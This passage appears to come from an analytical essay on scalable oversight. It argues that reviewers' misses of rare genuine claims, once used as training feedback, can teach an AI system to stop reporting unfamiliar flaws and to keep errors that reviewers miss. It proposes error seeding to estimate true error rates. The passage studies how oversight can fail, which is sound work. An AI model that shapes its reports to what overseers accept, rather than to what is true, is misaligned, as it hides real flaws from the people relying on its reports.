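If developers train AI systems on reviewers' verdicts, a miss can affect more than one claim. Experiments support some steps in this argument, and others are inferences.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss a larger share of genuine claims when these are rare | Experiments, mostly with images; inference for AI claims |
| Developers use the verdicts to train AI systems | Existing practice, though not for every queue |
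| A system trained on the verdicts repeats the misses | An experiment with blood cells; inference for written claims |
| The system stops submitting the kinds of claim that reviewers wrongly reject | Inference |

Recchia and colleagues say that scalable oversight is often framed as using evaluations as feedback for the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly lists retraining as one way overseers can respond to what they observe. The evidence for the third step comes from Epping and colleagues, whose neural networks missed almost as many blast cells as their training labels did.

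Suppose reviewers accept 80% of genuine reports about familiar kinds of flaw but only 20% about unfamiliar kinds. An AI system rewarded for each accepted report would get, on average, four times as much reward for reporting a genuine familiar flaw as for reporting a genuine unfamiliar one. If both were equally easy to find, training would push the system towards familiar flaws. Reviewers would then see even fewer unfamiliar ones, and might become still less willing to accept them.

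When AI output is mostly right, missed errors enter the training data as correct answers. In Yin and colleagues' model, the share of wrong labels is p × (1 − q(e)), the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 1% of the labels are wrong. Each wrong label repeats the AI's own mistake, so these errors don't cancel out as random slips might. If training then removed only the kinds of error that reviewers catch, the error rate they observe would fall from 4% to zero, but 1% of answers would still be wrong. This outcome is also an inference, since training could remove some undetected errors too.

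Developers could correct the estimated error rate by seeding known errors among the answers. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors and find errors in 4% of ordinary answers, the true error rate is about 5%. Yin and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate unbiased averages from imperfect labels. The correction doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and it underestimates the error rate if the seeded errors are easier to catch than the AI's natural mistakes.
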